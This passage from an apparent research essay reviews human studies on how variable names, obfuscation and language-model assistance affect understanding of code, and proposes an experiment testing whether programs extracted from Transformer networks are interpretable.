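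| Effect on response time (regression weight) | Recipe experiment | Clinical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the explanation | 3.77 | 3.3 |
| Number of new concepts | 8.44 | 4.6 |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 |

People also rated the explanations higher when the concepts had no names. None of these changes had much effect on accuracy.

An extracted program names every intermediate result, so the program for reversing tokens introduces 30 new variables. A converter could fold some of them into the lines that use them, but it could eliminate few completely, because the classifier takes them all as input. It's also unclear whether the finding applies to longer programs. One of the researchers' examples has seven lines, three of which define concepts. In a program of several hundred lines, a name that saves the reader from repeating a long calculation might well be worth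 learning.

The best evidence that people can use a learned program comes from inductive logic programming, in which software searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave participants examples of a relation between objects. The participants couldn't work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply the definition that the software had learned.

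This doesn't happen with every learned program. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) measures a program's value by comparing people's performance with and without it, so the measure can show that a program makes people worse. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) sets out a conjecture called the cognitive window. Under this conjecture, a program does harm if learning from it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can hold. It brings no benefit if following its instructions takes at least as much mental effort as a solution that needs less background knowledge.

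By this standard, the extracted Sort program should be useless to someone who wants to sort. A person can sort six digits in a few seconds, while running the 36-component program by hand means working out 288 intermediate values. But people who read extracted code already know how to sort. They want to know how the network does it and when it fails, and they have no easier way to find out. The conjecture is about performing a task, so it doesn't settle whether the code helps these readers understand the network.

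### Do better variable names help?

Names like `attn_0_3_outputs` could obviously be improved. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) measured how much good names help in ordinary code. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in 15-line functions. Each function came in three versions, using full words, three-letter abbreviations or single letters as names.

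One function was supposed to join two lists of equal length. It stored each item of the second list at `index + 1` instead of `index + length`, which overwrote items of the first. In the version with single-letter names, the faulty line reads `e[f + 1] = h`. Developers found 0.78 mistakes of this kind per minute when the names were full words, compared with 0.65 for abbreviations and 0.66 for single letters, a gain of about 19%. The choice of names made no significant difference for missing semicolons and other syntax errors, which people can find without understanding the code.

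*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports that 88 Java developers also found such mistakes about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. There was again no advantage for syntax errors.

These are modest gains in speed. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to find a mistake after three attempts, so their data can't show whether poor names stop people from understanding a function at all. Even in the single-letter version, every function began with a comment describing its purpose and the meaning of each variable. An extracted program has no such comments, and nobody could write them without first interpreting the program, so good names might matter more there than in the experiment.

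Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021), a summary of research on naming, reports controlled experiments in which different variable names did not significantly affect how well people could modify a function. It also notes that programmers associate certain letters with certain types and meanings, so even a single letter can be informative. The name `attn_0_3_outputs` is informative too, at least about which head produced the variable.

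*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the first of the four tests of understanding, predicting outputs. Fifty computer science undergraduates read Python and JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines and had to give the exact output for a particular input. The researchers made some versions harder to read without changing what the code did. They replaced the names with uninformative or misleading ones, broke up the order in which the code runs, or combined uninformative names with a broken-up order. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, later gave the same functions to seven language models. The table shows how often the students and the two best models were right:

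| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
| Uninformative names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Broken-up order | 34.2% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Uninformative names and broken-up order | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Uninformative names alone lowered the students' scores by less than two percentage points, while changing the order in which the code runs lowered them by more than six. This is mildly encouraging for the readability of extracted programs, which run from top to bottom and jump only within the branches of a predicate.

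The first row is more worrying, because the students got about 60% of the answers wrong even for short functions with their original names. Defenders of exact conversion argue that extracted Python is no harder to understand than other code of the same length. Even if they are right, students who can't run the program may still understand it poorly.

Le and colleagues also report that the most experienced students did best with misleading names, getting 55.6% right compared with 40.5% for the original code. They take this as a sign that experts rely on a program's structure instead of its names. But the 55.6% could come from as few as nine answers, so it may be chance.

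### Names supplied by a machine

A language model could choose better names for an extracted program. Reverse engineers already do something similar, because compiling software usually removes the variable names, and a decompiler can reconstruct readable code but not the names. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested DIRTY, a tool that uses a transformer to guess the missing names and types.

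The 40 participants, mostly students, all had some experience of reverse engineering. Each answered two questions about each of four functions of up to 50 lines. They had to work out, for example, what value a variable would have at a given line, or what a block of code was for. For each function, the researchers decided at random whether a participant saw DIRTY's names or generic ones such as `a1`.

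DIRTY's names didn't lead to significantly more correct answers or faster ones, but the estimates are imprecise. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the odds of a correct answer with DIRTY could have been anywhere from about 40% lower to 45% higher. The study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one Hofmeister and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues also didn't test names written by people, so their result is weak evidence about whether good names would have helped.

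One question shows how a bad name can mislead readers. It concerns a function that visits every node of a tree and calls a second function on each. The arguments are the tree, the function to call, and extra information to pass along. DIRTY labelled the extra information as a comparison function and gave the real function a generic label, `e`. A careful reader could spot the mistake because the code calls `e`. Almost everyone who saw the generic names answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names answered incorrectly. One of them explained that "the variable names were very intuitive".

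Participants who answered correctly had mostly looked at how the code used each variable. Across all the questions, participants who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did. Participants also strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the generic ones. Asking readers whether a program is easier to understand is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

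The tree example shows that exact conversion does not guarantee correct variable names. Renaming a variable never changes a program's output, so the rewrite is exact whether the new name is right or wrong, and a solver that compares the program before and after renaming will accept either. If a language model renamed all the variables in an extracted program, the code would still match the network on every input, but the names would be unverified claims about what each variable means.

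One Dyck-2 table detects mismatched neighbouring brackets, and a model might reasonably name its output `bracket_mismatch`. A reader would then expect the variable to flag the last bracket in `({}}` too, but it doesn't. The old name was unhelpful, but it wouldn't have caused this mistake.

### Reading with a language model's help

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to each work out how two decompiled programs functioned and how someone could break into them. Each participant could consult a language model for one of the two programs, chosen at random. The model could summarise functions, rename variables, look for security flaws and answer questions. Afterwards, the participants wrote an explanation of each program, which two researchers scored from 0 to 8.

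The model nearly doubled the novices' understanding per minute, to a level that didn't differ significantly from the experts'. It didn't significantly improve the experts' understanding per minute. With the model's help, the experts finished four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, much faster. But they took more than three times as long with it on two functions that the researchers had designed for the study.

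Extracted programs are probably more like those two functions. A language model can recognise Base64 decoding because it has seen many versions, but nobody has documented a network that sorts by a mixture of heuristics. The toy program for a1b2b2a is an exception, since researchers know its algorithm well. The evidence is still slim, because only six functions showed a significant difference.

Basque and colleagues also counted the names, types and comments that participants added to the code. Participants who added more of their own tended to understand more, but the number that the language model added showed no such relationship. Participants also tended to understand a function faster when the model summarised it and they then chose a name for it. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces people to commit to a view of what the code does, and that they lose some of this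 benefit when the model chooses the name.

The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that people who understand a function find it easier to name. Nobody assigned participants to choose names themselves, so the data can't separate the two. If the first explanation is right, an extracted program with every variable already labelled might help readers less than one they label themselves.

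The model also misled three participants who asked it to look for security flaws. It reported a buffer overflow, a common type of memory error, that didn't exist, and all three included it in their written explanations. They also spent far longer than average on the functions involved. They had the code throughout and could have checked, but checking that a flaw doesn't exist takes a lot of work. Overall, mistaken explanations were equally common with and without the model, at ten of 48 in each case.

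### How a summary of exact code goes wrong

According to *DecompileBench* (2025), language models can produce decompiled code that looks coherent, but reverse engineers doubt that it behaves like the original. Converting a network exactly into code removes that doubt about the code, but an English summary of the code could still be wrong.

Suppose a model describes the Dyck-2 program like this: "It detects when a closing bracket doesn't match, and passes a warning to every later position." This is fluent and roughly right, but it leaves out the mismatches that the table misses and the exception at position 3. Someone who checked the summary against the program's final answers would rarely notice these omissions, because other components usually compensate for the missed mismatches and the exception. To find them, they would have to test the summary against the components it describes, for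 instance by listing every pair of brackets that the table treats as a mismatch.

A summary can also be based on the name of the task instead of the code. If the file is called `sort.py`, a model will naturally write "this program sorts its input". More detail doesn't solve the problem, because the model can add a plausible account of how sorting usually works. Readers can't tell from the summary alone which sentences came from the code.

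### Scoring code with language models

If language models can summarise code, researchers could use them to measure how understandable it is, which would be much cheaper than recruiting programmers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a way to do this for programs that choose an agent's actions. One language model describes the program in English, and a second tries to rebuild the program from that description alone. The score, called LINT, is higher the more closely the rebuilt program resembles the original.

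LINT scores fell, as expected, when programs were deliberately made harder to read, which was assumed to make them less interpretable. The test included no human readers, so it does not show that LINT predicts what people can do with a program.

If the method were applied to extracted transformer code, a description could repeat a lookup table row by row, which would allow a perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. A word limit would prevent this. Scoring similarity by outputs could also be misleading. Given the description "it sorts the digits", the second model would write an ordinary sorting function, whose outputs would match the extracted program's on almost all inputs. The rebuilt program would score close to perfect despite having none of the original's components or mistakes. Scoring only the inputs that the network gets wrong would be a stricter test.

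Language models also don't read code quite as people do. In Le and colleagues' experiment, misleading names lowered the students' scores by only 2.4 percentage points, but lowered the two best models' scores by 12.0 and 10.8. Changing names might therefore improve a model's score a lot but make little difference to people. Models trained to reason step by step tended to have difficulty with the same functions as the students, while other models showed almost no such pattern. All seven models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be harder to mislead. But researchers can't know which changes a model would judge correctly without first comparing its scores with people's on extracted code.

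### The missing experiment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) argues that researchers can't set a model's interpretability directly. They can only change the model or its presentation, such as the number of inputs it uses, and measure what people can then do. For extracted programs, the obvious thing to change is the form in which people see the network.

Sorting would be a suitable task because researchers could run the network on every possible list and find all its mistakes. One group of readers would get the discretised network's weights, a second the original code, and a third the rewritten code. A fourth would get a pruned program, from which the researchers had removed components until it matched the network on only, say, 95% of lists. A fifth would get only the sentence "this network sorts lists of digits, with occasional mistakes". This last group is needed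 because an explanation's effect is the difference it makes compared with having no explanation, as described in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*.

Every group except the last should receive the complete network. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) points out that experiments on predicting a model's behaviour usually show people only part of the model. For an extracted program, readers should also get the file of classifier weights, which would be tempting to leave out, because they could not predict the program's answers without it.

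The questions could follow the four tests:

| Test | What the reader does | Score without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Gives the network's answers for 20 lists, ten of which it sorts wrongly | 10 out of 20, by sorting every list correctly |
| Predicting the effect of an edit | Says which of 20 lists would get a different answer after a change to one entry of a predicate, when half of them would | About 10 out of 20, by guessing |
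| Locating a fault | Names the component that the researchers secretly altered, given some lists that now come out wrong | 1 in 36, by guessing |
| Stating the algorithm briefly | Describes the method in 100 words, which someone who hasn't seen the network uses to answer the first two sets of questions | About 20 out of 40 |

Readers shouldn't be able to run the network in the first test, because they could then get every answer without reading anything. In the other tests, they should have a debugger, because Friedman and colleagues present it as one of the main advantages of code. The group with the weights would need an equivalent tool that displays the value of every variable, so that differences in tools don't affect the comparison between the two forms of the network.

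Secretly altering a component gives the third test a definite right answer. The network's natural mistakes often don't have one, as Lee and colleagues' ranking errors show. Readers of the pruned program might be unable to find the altered component because pruning might have removed it. Their score should reflect this, since losing components is a drawback of pruning.

Reading the weights would be easier than it sounds, because the attention tables in a discretised Transformer Program contain only zeros and ones, and a patient reader could copy the predicates straight from them. Comparing the group that reads the weights with the group that reads the code would show how much printing the weights as code helps. To learn how much the training constraints help, the researchers would also need a group that studies an ordinary transformer of similar accuracy.

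Reading a network in one form affects how a person reads it in another, so each participant should see a different network in each form, in an order that varies from person to person. Hofmeister and colleagues used this kind of rotation for their three naming styles. The experiment would need about 77 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two forms, if that difference were as large, relative to the variation between people, as the effect of names in their study. Basque and colleagues' participants spent more than an hour on each program, so the experiment would take each person most of a working day. Shorter versions could use smaller networks, such as those for the Histogram task.

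Participants would also need training, because a test of people who don't know what `select_closest` does would mostly measure their unfamiliarity with the format.

If readers did better with the rewritten code than with the original, the experiment wouldn't show why, because rewriting changes several things at once. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists some features of an explanation that might matter, such as its basic units, their number, and whether they build on one another. Smaller follow-up experiments could vary these separately. One could print a predicate as a table instead of a series of branches, much as *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared formats for predictive models. Another could randomly assign readers either to name the variables themselves or to receive names from a language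 model, which would test Basque and colleagues' explanation directly.

The results could count against interpretability by construction. If people who read the code as first printed did no better at predicting the effects of edits and finding faults than people who studied an ordinary transformer, building the network to be converted would not have made it easier to understand. If only the rewritten code helped, the benefit would come mostly from the rewriting. Readers of the pruned program might write the best short descriptions of the network but make the worst predictions of its mistakes. Which version to give people would then depend on whether they wanted to learn the network's general method or find out when it fails.
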